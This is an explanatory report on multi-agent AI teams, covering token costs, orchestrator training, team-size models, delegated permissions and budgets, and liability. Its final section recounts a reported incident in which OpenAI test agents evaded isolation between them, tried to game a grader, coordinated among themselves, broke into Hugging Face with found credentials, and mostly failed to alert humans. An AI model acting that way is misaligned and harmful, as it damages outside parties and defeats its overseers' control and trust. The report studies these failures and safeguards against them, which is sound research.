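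The figure comes from a private test of models that are now old, and the single agent and the team probably did not use the same number of tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as the single agent.

Anthropic itself attributes most of the benefit to this token use. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that teams work mainly because they can read more than fits in one context. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 also improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did, so a company with an outdated model should probably replace it before building a team.

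Anthropic concluded that teams suit valuable tasks with many independent parts, and that most coding work had too few such parts. Reid and colleagues found parallel coding tools in use by mid-2026, which shows that the conclusion about coding soon became outdated.

### Training a model to run a team

Anthropic's account is mostly about prompts. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, instead trained a model to organise teams. During reinforcement learning, the orchestrator could create subagents and delegate work to them as it would call any other tool. The training changed only the orchestrator. Its subagents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and it treated their answers as outside information, like search results.

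Freezing the subagents addresses the credit assignment problem. If the battery study gets the market size wrong, nine of the ten searchers may have done their work well, but a training signal based on the final answer would penalise them too. With the subagents frozen, the signal applies only to how the orchestrator divided and combined the work.

The reward for an answer y to a task x has three terms:

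r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The first term, r_parallel, rewards launching subagents, because early in training the orchestrator tended to fall back on doing everything itself, which the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. The orchestrator can earn this reward by launching subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term, r_finish, rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the answer.

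Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1 and both weights are 0.2. An orchestrator that works alone and answers correctly earns 1. If it launches many searchers but only a tenth of them finish and its answer is wrong, it earns 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. If it launches searchers that all finish and its answer is correct, it earns 1.4. The Kimi Team reduced both weights to zero over the course of training, so by the end only the quality of the answer counted, and the two correct orchestrators would earn the same reward.

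A limit on time still favours the one with the team. The Kimi Team measured time in critical steps, which count only the longest branch of each stage:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ)

Here S_main,ₜ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ is the number taken by subagent i. If three searchers take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 1 + 30 = 31 steps. Splitting the longest search evenly between two agents reduces the count to 1 + 15 = 16, although the searchers still take 52 steps in total. Adding ten more searchers with 12 steps each would not change the count. The measure therefore rewards dividing work evenly but does not penalise the total amount of work.

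The training tasks did not include instructions to use a team. Many required searching numerous independent sources or reading long documents, and were hard to finish one step at a time within the limits. As training progressed, accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose.

On WideSearch, which tests the collection of many facts, the team scored 79.0 and the single agent 72.7. The team also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast, and its advantage was largest at the highest target score. According to Kimi's website, the team cut running time by 80% on internal tests, which would be a fivefold speed-up. On BrowseComp, the team scored 78.4 and the plain single agent 60.6. But the single agent scored 74.9 when the software discarded its accumulated history whenever the context filled up, so about four fifths of the team's apparent gain was available without a team.

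These comparisons set a team against a single agent, so they do not show how much the training added to what a good prompt could achieve. Outsiders also cannot reproduce the training from the published details, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), although it calls Kimi K2.5 the most openly documented commercial case in its sample. Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents for K2.5 and up to 300 for its successor, K2.6. The survey found no comparable evidence of training behind the coding products OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, although both let users run agents in parallel or create subagents.

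OpenAI has since described a different approach, in much less detail. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in interviews in September 2026 that the company sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents. The agents have tools for messaging one another, and the training encourages them to reach goals together. Brown called this training very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He credited the success mainly to more general and powerful models and did not say what else had changed.

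In Kimi's system, one agent runs the team and the others report to it. Agents that have learned to message their peers can form their own structure, which may not be part of any single agent's plan. They may do this outside the tasks their developers intended, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's proof, it can.

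According to OpenAI's figures, reported in International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 agents first worked for about 50 hours on a related problem. OpenAI then assigned roughly 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes, and after 88 hours they had a proof. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That comes to 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were very long, the agents used most of their tokens for their own reasoning rather than for talking to one another.

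Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* reports that OpenAI released this version along with the written argument. Anyone can therefore test whether the formal proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to confirm that it proves the statement the prize requires. When OpenAI announced the proof, nobody outside the company had verified it, and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. OpenAI is the only source for the figures on agents, hours and messages.

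Even a correct proof would not show that the problem needed 10,000 agents. Brown said he had no evidence that it did, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried the smaller team because such large runs are expensive. Brown gave less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents and most of it to the underlying model. He had worked on OpenAI's multi-agent research and had little reason to play it down, so his judgement deserves some weight, but it does not replace the comparison that OpenAI didn't run.

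### When teams help and when they hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest controlled comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on up to six kinds of task, with five arrangements of agents. The baseline was a single agent. In the independent arrangement, agents worked separately and another agent joined their answers without comparing them. A centralised team had an orchestrator. In a decentralised team, every agent could message every other. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents. All 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement used the same prompts and tools.

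They also gave teams and single agents the same total budget, so a team of four had to share what one agent would otherwise have used. This removes the advantage Anthropic's team had. The table shows the average score of a single agent and the relative change when a team did the work.

| Task | Single agent's score | Independent agents | Team with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
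| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |

An orchestrator clearly helped on only one of the six. Across all tasks and team arrangements, the average change was −0.3%. The estimates for software and command-line work are the least certain because each combination covered only 20 tasks.

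Judging from the logs, finance and planning seem to have come out so differently because finance tasks were easier to divide. For a question about a merger, one agent read the news, another read the company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent did the same work in sequence and had too little room left for detailed analysis. In Minecraft, a single agent could craft a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between agents used up the budget.

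Kim and colleagues propose that a team is unlikely to improve on a single agent that already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule has weaker statistical support than they suggest. Their strictest checks don't support the claim behind it, that extra agents help less as the single agent's score rises. The checks do support a link between the single agent's score and the team's, but that shows only that a team usually does well on the tasks one agent does well. The rule did hold in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software and command-line work, but not in office tasks, where a decentralised team improved on a single agent's 62.9% by about 6%. The threshold is a reasonable first guess for a company choosing a set-up, as long as the company then tests it.

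In the study's best-known figures, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, apparently because an orchestrator catches mistakes before they reach the answer. These figures estimate, from the logs, the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. The differences in failure rates were much smaller. By the paper's averages, a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, centralised teams on 53.7% and independent agents on 63.0%, which is 1.18 times the single agent's rate. An orchestrator therefore seems to prevent some of the errors that independent agents make. The amplification factor had no clear effect on performance once Kim and colleagues had accounted for the other measures of coordination.

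*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), sorts such failures into 14 kinds, which Kim and colleagues use in three groups. Specification failures come from the set-up, for example when the instructions don't tell the battery team whether to count commercial batteries. Misalignment between agents means they work at cross purposes, as when one searcher reports units sold and another reports revenue. In verification failures, a checker approves a wrong figure or never sees it. A more capable searcher might make fewer errors in its own work, but it cannot supply a definition that the instructions left out.

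A team's structure affects which errors occur. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the rate at which agents overlooked information they needed fell from between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents to 8.3% with an orchestrator. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, were most common in hybrid teams, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% in centralised teams, so adding direct messages between agents to an orchestrator's team created more confusion than it removed.

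On one web research benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator when the team used Anthropic's models. A weak orchestrator directing strong subagents scored 0.42, while a team made up entirely of strong models scored 0.32. Anthropic had built its own team of research agents on the opposite assumption, that the orchestrator needs the strongest model. Perhaps the subagents matter more because the orchestrator can only combine what they find. With OpenAI's and Google's models, however, the same kind of mixing lowered the score.

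The strongest models in the main study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Kim and colleagues also tested their formula on newer models that they had not used to build it. Its predictions for teams were off by about six percentage points on average, which supports using the results as a guide to web research, the only kind of work tested. The test doesn't show whether the results hold for newer models on other kinds of work.

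### How many agents to use

A small model shows why a team can become too large. Let T(n) be the time that n agents need, as a share of the time one agent needs:

T(n) = s + (1 − s)/n + k(n − 1)

The first term, s, is the share of the work that can't be split, such as planning the study and writing the conclusion. The agents divide the rest equally. Each agent after the first adds k for coordination, because somebody has to write its instructions and read its report.

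Suppose the battery study would take one agent ten hours, and let s = 0.2 and k = 0.005. Then two hours of the work can't be split among agents, and each extra agent adds three minutes.

| Agents | Indivisible work | Divided work | Coordination | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h | 8 h | 0 | 10 h | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 h | 2 h | 9 min | 4 h 9 min | 2.4 |
| 13 | 2 h | 37 min | 36 min | 3 h 13 min | 3.1 |
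| 100 | 2 h | 5 min | 4 h 57 min | 7 h 2 min | 1.4 |
| 160 | 2 h | 3 min | 7 h 57 min | 10 h | 1.0 |

The best size is √((1 − s)/k) = √160, or about 13 agents. At that point, one more agent would add as much coordination time as it saved by dividing the work. The first few agents bring most of the benefit. Going from one to four saves nearly six hours, while going from four to 13 saves less than one. Cutting coordination to a fifth (k = 0.001) would raise the best size to 28 agents and the speed-up to 3.9. But no team could be more than five times as fast as one agent, because two of the ten hours of work can't be divided.

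The coordination term assumes that subagents report only to the orchestrator. If every pair of agents had to confer for the same three minutes, one pair at a time, coordination time would grow with the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, and the best team would have 6 agents and a speed-up of 2.4. Kim and colleagues found steep growth of this kind in practice. Their fitted formula for the total number of turns, 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. A single agent took 7.2. They fitted the formula to averages for arrangements with at most four agents, so the figures for six and ten are extrapolations. The formula also does not fully separate the effect of a team's size from that of its structure.

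The model assumes equal shares, although a stage lasts as long as its slowest searcher. It also ignores failed subagents, the time it takes to relaunch them, and cost. If the company paid for all 13 agents for the full three hours, it would buy about 42 agent-hours of work, compared with 17 for the team of four. Most importantly, T(n) measures only how soon the team finishes, not whether the answer is right. Extra agents may catch errors, but they may also repeat them if they run on the same model. But a single agent can lose track of a long task as its context fills, so a team might have an advantage beyond its extra hours of labour.

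Accuracy can also peak at a moderate team size. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy with Flash was highest at seven agents, while centralised teams using Pro gained little beyond five.

### More ability or only more speed

Some researchers at OpenAI describe swarms as a new scaling law, meaning a dependable way to turn computing power into better results. The precedent is o1, the model OpenAI used in 2024 to show that longer reasoning before an answer greatly improved performance. Sceptics reply that a swarm mostly reaches the same result with more tokens. Both sides accept that a team uses more computing power, but they disagree about whether a single agent could reach the same result with equal resources and enough time.

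Anthropic's more recent tests suggest that fewer agents can often do as well as a larger team. According to Understanding AI, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the model's technical document) reports that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Similarly, in the Kimi result on BrowseComp, better handling of one agent's context recovered most of the team's lead.

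Other results are harder to explain by speed alone. The 81% gain in financial analysis came with equal budgets, so division of labour itself must have helped. The newsletter also describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had ample time and resources. The team completed one task that no single agent did. The advantage was greatest on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. There were few examples, but the pattern is plausible because such checks let a team discard a bad branch before it affects the rest.

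Teams seem mainly to finish work sooner, at a higher cost. They also make a system more capable when the work has separate parts that are each too large for one context, or when agents can test partial results. A company that needs its battery study by the afternoon has a good reason to pay for ten search agents, but if it can wait until next week, a single agent with well-managed context is the better first choice.

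Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated how much extra agent time swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol need to work faster. He borrows a measure from the economics of research, in which n workers progress n^λ times as fast as one. If λ is 1, doubling the workers doubles the speed, and lower values mean that workers increasingly get in one another's way. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7, similar to estimates for human teams. At those values, working ten times as fast takes 27 to 100 agents, and so 2.7 to 10 times as many agent-hours. In this formula, unlike T(n), adding agents always increases speed, so it gives no best team size and should not be applied to teams much larger than those Ord studied.

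In AI research, speed can lead to greater ability, because faster experiments can produce a better model sooner. Brown did not expect this to make such research a hundred times as fast any time soon, but he did not rule out a threefold gain. The gain is limited partly because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and this waiting is part of s in the team-size model. If waiting took up a third of a project and more agents could not shorten it, adding agents could never make the project more than three times as fast, even with no coordination overhead.

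## What authority does an agent have when another agent created it, and who answers for it?

When the orchestrator of the battery study adds a Korean searcher halfway through the work, it also has to decide what the searcher may do, such as whether it may read company files or buy a report. Nobody at the company chose this searcher, so any authority it has must come from the company through the orchestrator. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes this kind of delegation from splitting a task into parts, because delegation also passes on authority and assigns responsibility for the result.

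### How authority passes down the chain

*Bounded Agents* (2026) represents a chain of delegation as an ordered list, p₀, p₁, …, pₙ. The first member is a person, and each later member gets its authority from the one before it. In the battery study, p₀ is the analyst who asked for the study, p₁ is the orchestrator and p₂ is the Korean searcher. Each agent's permissions, S(pᵢ), follow from one rule:

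S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ∩ R(pᵢ)

R(pᵢ) is the set of permissions that the agent's role needs, and ∩ means that the agent gets only the permissions in both sets. Suppose the orchestrator may read the web, read the sales records and buy data, while the searcher's role calls for reading the web, buying data and posting on forums. The searcher may read the web and buy data. It can't post on forums because the orchestrator can't, and it can't read the sales records because its role doesn't need them. The software that runs the agents computes the overlap, so even an orchestrator that defines a role too broadly can't grant permissions it doesn't have.

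A list of permitted tools is often too coarse a limit on an agent's authority. Tomašev and colleagues would also limit the operations an agent can perform with each tool, so that a search agent could read certain rows of a database but not change them. They would separately limit which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent that uses a payment card competently may be a poor judge of whether another agent should have one.

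Each permission also needs an expiry time and a fresh check before the agent does anything consequential. Suppose the searcher's access to a paid database runs until 5 p.m., but the company withdraws the orchestrator's access at noon. If the software checked the searcher only at launch, the searcher could keep using the database for five hours. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that prevents this by checking the whole chain from the subagent back to the original grant, without relying on earlier approvals. It confirms that each agent signed the permission it passed on, that none of them widened it, and that no permission in the chain has been withdrawn.

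Such checks take time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, compares two ways of organising them. In the first, the orchestrator asks a central server for each narrower permission. The company can withdraw permissions easily, but every delegation has to wait for the server. In the second, the orchestrator makes a narrower copy of its own digital credential without contacting the issuer. This avoids the wait, but the company may have no quick way to cancel copies that agents have already passed on. South calls this problem largely unsolved and suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows. A searcher that makes ten requests a second could make 36,000 in the hour before its credential expires, but a limit of 200 operations would stop it after 20 seconds.

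Deciding what permissions a role needs is harder than enforcing them. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ask how a company can set minimal permissions for an agent whose actions it can't fully predict. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of the proposals, found no settled way to describe a task's limits in a form that both software and users can interpret. The proposals agree on narrowing permissions at each step and recording the chain of delegation, but the review treats this agreement as an intuition shared by a few early sources. Setting permissions is harder still when an orchestrator invents roles during the work. AgentCap reduces the difficulty with rules that specify which types of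 agent may delegate to which, and how long the chain may grow, so the company can review a few types in advance even though it can't review each subagent.

Narrow permissions can also make an answer misleading. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks which liabilities could change the value of a company. A retrieval agent searches the deal documents but can't open a restricted workspace containing a memo about one such liability. A second agent summarises what the first found. Both agents stayed within their permissions, but the analyst would be wrong to treat the summary as complete. Subagents therefore have to report what they couldn't read as well as what they found.

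### Why budgets must be divided, not copied

Three searchers can all hold the same permission to read a web page because reading doesn't use the page up, but money spent by one agent is no longer available to the others. Suppose the company gives the orchestrator $10,000 to buy market data, and the orchestrator tells three subagents that each may spend "up to $10,000". All three pass the subset test because none has a higher limit than its creator, but together they can spend $30,000. If each creates three more subagents on the same terms, the nine new agents alone can spend $90,000.

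The orchestrator has to divide the budget instead. If agent A spends c_A itself and gives its subagents budgets B₁ to Bₖ, the rule is

c_A + B₁ + … + Bₖ ≤ B_A

where B_A is A's own budget. The orchestrator could give $3,000 to each searcher and keep $1,000 for itself. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) contains a proof that this rule protects the whole budget, however long the chain. An agent without subagents can't exceed its own budget. Its creator can't either, because the creator's spending and its subagents' budgets all fit within the creator's budget. The same argument applies at each level up to the orchestrator.

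The proof assumes that software stops every agent at its limit, which is hard to do. *Agent Contracts* (2026) applies the same division to tokens, computing time and other resources, but its monitor checks usage only between actions, so a single action can exceed the limit before anyone knows how much it uses. Simple programming errors can also let agents exceed their limits. *Concordat* (2026) presents working software that subtracts a subagent's allowance from its creator's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent that gave a subagent minus $500 would have increased its own allowance by $500. The developers fixed this in the next version.

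*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases between 2023 and 2026 in which agents exceeded their budgets. In one typical pattern, an agent retries a failed step for a few cents each time until the bill reaches thousands of dollars. The catalogue includes only overruns, so it can't show how common they are.

Zhu and Wang show in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) that lost messages can cause a team to overspend even when its budget was divided correctly. In their example, an orchestrator is authorised to make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply never arrives, so the control software assumes that A has failed and returns A's allowance to the pool. B uses it to make a second payment. A's original request then goes through, so the team has made three payments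 when it was authorised to make only two.

Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until the payment service confirms what happened, however long that takes. Each dollar must always count as available, on its way to a subagent, reserved, held because of an uncertain payment, spent or written off, and these six amounts must add up to the original budget. Zhu and Wang accept that a lost reply can lock up money nobody spent and leave a searcher unable to continue. They checked their design with formal models and simulated crashes, but not in a production system.

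### Borrowed authority, orphaned subagents and missing owners

Suppose a search agent that isn't allowed to buy anything tells a purchasing agent that the study needs a $4,000 report, and the purchasing agent buys it with its payment card. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which an agent uses its authority on behalf of another agent that lacks that authority. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this mistake because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. In a variant, the agent that lacks a permission launches a new agent that has it.

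The subset rule blocks the variant, because no agent can give its subagent a permission that it lacks. It doesn't block the purchase of the report, because the purchasing agent holds its card legitimately. Blocking that purchase requires re-authorisation at the moment of payment, when the payment software has to check that the company approved this purchase for this task. A message from another agent doesn't count as proof. Tomašev and colleagues expect the risk to grow as chains lengthen, because each agent tends to carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule. They recommend that agents ask for clarification when a request is permitted but ambiguous.

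To keep subagents from outliving their creator, Reid and colleagues recommend that every agent pass a shutdown signal on to the agents it launched. A crashed orchestrator can't send the signal, so each subagent also needs a time limit. Caps on the number of subagents limit the damage in the meantime, but they have to apply to the whole team, not just to each agent. If every agent may create five others and the chain may have three levels below the orchestrator, the team can reach 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents. *Bounded Agents* proposes ceilings on the length of the chain, the computing cost and the number of irreversible actions. The system sets these ceilings at the start, and the agents can't raise them.

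Work can continue after every agent has stopped. Examples in *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) include an action scheduled for later, a separate program that an agent started, and saved instructions that affect other agents. The paper proposes that a shutdown controller cancel tasks, switch off schedules and withdraw access, using records that the agents can't alter. The controller would then look for anything that could restart. But shutdown can't undo an email that a searcher has already sent to a supplier.

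Some subagents can't be traced to a named owner. According to Reid and colleagues, this happens when several people share an account, when an agent serves several people without recording whose task it is doing, or when the company's identity system doesn't link agents to people. South describes a related problem in which a company's logs record an agent's action as if the user had performed it. The remedy is a credential that identifies both the user who gave the authority and the agent that used it, with a separate identity for each running copy of the agent.

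*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes owning an agent from delegating to it. In its example, Alice owns a trading agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission lapses when the period ends, but her ownership doesn't depend on it, so she can still answer for the trades. This distinction matters even more for a subagent that exists for only a few minutes. Its permissions should end with its task, but the record of who owned it has to last as long as someone might complain about what it did.

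Researchers disagree about how much of this is ready to use. Reid and colleagues write that mature standards can already close the gaps between agents and their owners. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, found that they covered delegation only partly in simple cases and not at all in chains with several links. These assessments can both be right, because a company can register its agents and name an owner for each but has no standard way to show that a subagent's subagent is still acting within the owner's instructions.

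NIST's work is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues propose a demonstration project that would apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies, leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. They ask, for example, whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task, which matters for subagents created on the spot. Their paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

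### Finding the cause and finding the owner

Investigators can identify the agent that caused an outcome (causal attribution) without identifying the principal who answers for it (principal attribution), and vice versa. The company may learn from a log that searcher 7 published a confidential price but be unable to tell which department launched that agent, because departments share an account. Or it may know that all ten searchers belong to the market research team but not which one introduced an error.

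Reid and colleagues describe three obstacles to finding the cause of a harm. The record may have gaps, it may be complete but too complicated for investigators to identify the decisive step, or the harm may have come from many individually reasonable actions. Better records and tools can help with the first two obstacles but not the third.

Suppose ten searchers use a small statistics website that covers all ten countries in the study. Each sends 30 requests a minute, well below the site's limit of 60 per visitor. Together they send 300, but the site can handle only 200, so it goes down. If any one searcher had been absent, the other nine would still have sent 270 requests a minute and brought the site down. Under a common test of causation, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, so by that test no single searcher caused the outage. The site would have stayed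 up if the orchestrator had launched only six searchers, but ten was a reasonable number for ten countries.

Reid and colleagues argue that only the whole group of agents can count as the cause of such harm. They recommend deciding in advance who is accountable, such as the system's owner or the person who approved it, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one agent at fault. The owner of the battery study would then have to respond to the outage without first deciding which of the ten searchers was to blame. Engineers would still need the causal record to see that the fix is a shared limit on requests.

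### Who is liable for a subagent that nobody specified

A company's internal rules about accountability don't determine who owes compensation to an outsider. Suppose the Korean searcher publishes a competitor's trade secret, and no person wrote the searcher's instructions or knew that the agent existed. The competitor could have a claim against the user who asked for the study, the deployer that ran the agents or the developer that trained the model. In the battery study the user works for the deployer, but a firm could also sell such studies to outside customers.

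The argument for holding the user liable is that the user started the work and benefits from it. This is persuasive if the user asked for trade secrets. Otherwise, that is too much to expect of the user, and Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a user could reasonably audit a subagent many links down the chain.

The deployer has much more control. It sets the permissions, caps the number of subagents and keeps the logs, so it can reduce the risk without knowing which subagents will exist. The deployer may object that the model wrote the searcher's instructions. Air Canada argued something similar in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about fares. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts and didn't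 involve subagents, but it is hard to see why a company that is responsible for its chatbot wouldn't also be responsible for an agent the chatbot created.

The deployer may then blame the developer, particularly if the developer trained the model to create subagents, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5. If a model often writes reckless instructions, the same fault will appear at many companies, and the developer is in the best position to correct it. The developer can reply that it did not control which files and payment cards each company connected to the model.

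Tomašev and colleagues propose to settle liability through contracts. If A hires B and B hires C, A holds B liable for C's failure, and B then seeks compensation from C. This can work when the agents belong to different companies. Inside one company, however, the subagent has no money and no legal standing to make a contract, so a claim can't pass beyond the deployer. The deployer is therefore the most sensible party to hold liable by default. It could recover its losses from the developer if the model was defective, or from a user who gave unlawful instructions.

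For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. Software owns nothing, so the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability. Asking a person leaves the decision to a human, but someone who receives too many requests may start approving them without proper checks. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a company puts people into the chain to take the blame although they have no real control over the outcome. An employee who approves hundreds of subagents a day without time to read their instructions would be in that position.

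## How have large groups of agents behaved in practice?

The permissions, budgets and shutdown signals described so far are designed for teams that somebody launched and knows about. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents formed a group that nobody had planned. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they divided work among themselves, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

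*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest public account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. The three researchers read the agents' messages and written reasoning, and based their statements about what an agent believed or wanted on that text.

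### How the group formed

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days. For an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, the task was unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw doesn't allow a break-in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass, and in doing so they bypassed the isolation between them and tried to bypass the scoring.

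On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents could read its messages, and asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

One agent became a coordinator on the first morning. It arrived about ten hours after the first message, with the same task as the founder of the board and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its own work. The new agent reasoned that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything", then sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back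 to the coordinator.

The group was a loose network. One very busy member had a lot of influence for an agent that nobody had put in charge, but other agents still issued about 90% of the assignments. Agents chose an "owner" for a shared file, called a "hold" to tell others to stop, and could veto a proposal. In one case, an owner went silent and its file disappeared. Another agent checked how the group had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file from its own copy when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. In a less careful case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead.

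The group also had trouble telling who had written a message. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. These let a reader check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. At least 19 agents published keys that day, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

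Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the others. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that might end their runs. One agent that had agreed to such an experiment tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of agents, and the first agent appears to have gone ahead. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached the group's results, even with a very long run.

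The agents spent much of this effort trying to satisfy a grader that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI did not use. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, and without such a grader they could have passed at once. But a paper about the test had led them to believe that a grader would also read their records and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way.

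### How the attack spread

The agents targeted Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the supposed grader. One agent found working credentials on 10 July. Early the next morning it announced that it could read data on the company's servers, and a second agent confirmed this. About 20% of the agents on the board were then taking part in the attack, and the share soon passed 90%. New arrivals joined quickly, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part. Several agents coordinated the work and assigned separate parts of it to others.

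Orders explain little of this rush. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It found that only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the others. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, but the gap between the first two reasons and the last two is wide. Hundreds of agents already had the same goal when they learned of a success, and most needed no further instruction to join.

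The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused altogether, saying the activity was malicious. A second continued the attack but decided not to use a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the third agent obeyed. More often, an agent noted the objection and carried on, like one that wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

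Up to a tenth of the 533 agents, or about 50, never joined. They did not necessarily refuse, since some may have run out of budget or been busy with something else.

None of the agents alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some of these reasoned that reporting was not their task and others that they had no user to tell, and they did not look for a way to report. Several agents raised their concerns on the message board instead. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) notes that agents sometimes asked one another what was allowed.

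### Who noticed

OpenAI had an early warning on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of a shared internal system caused an outage during earlier test runs. A security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the system and wiped the messages agents had left there. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the new board appeared a day later.

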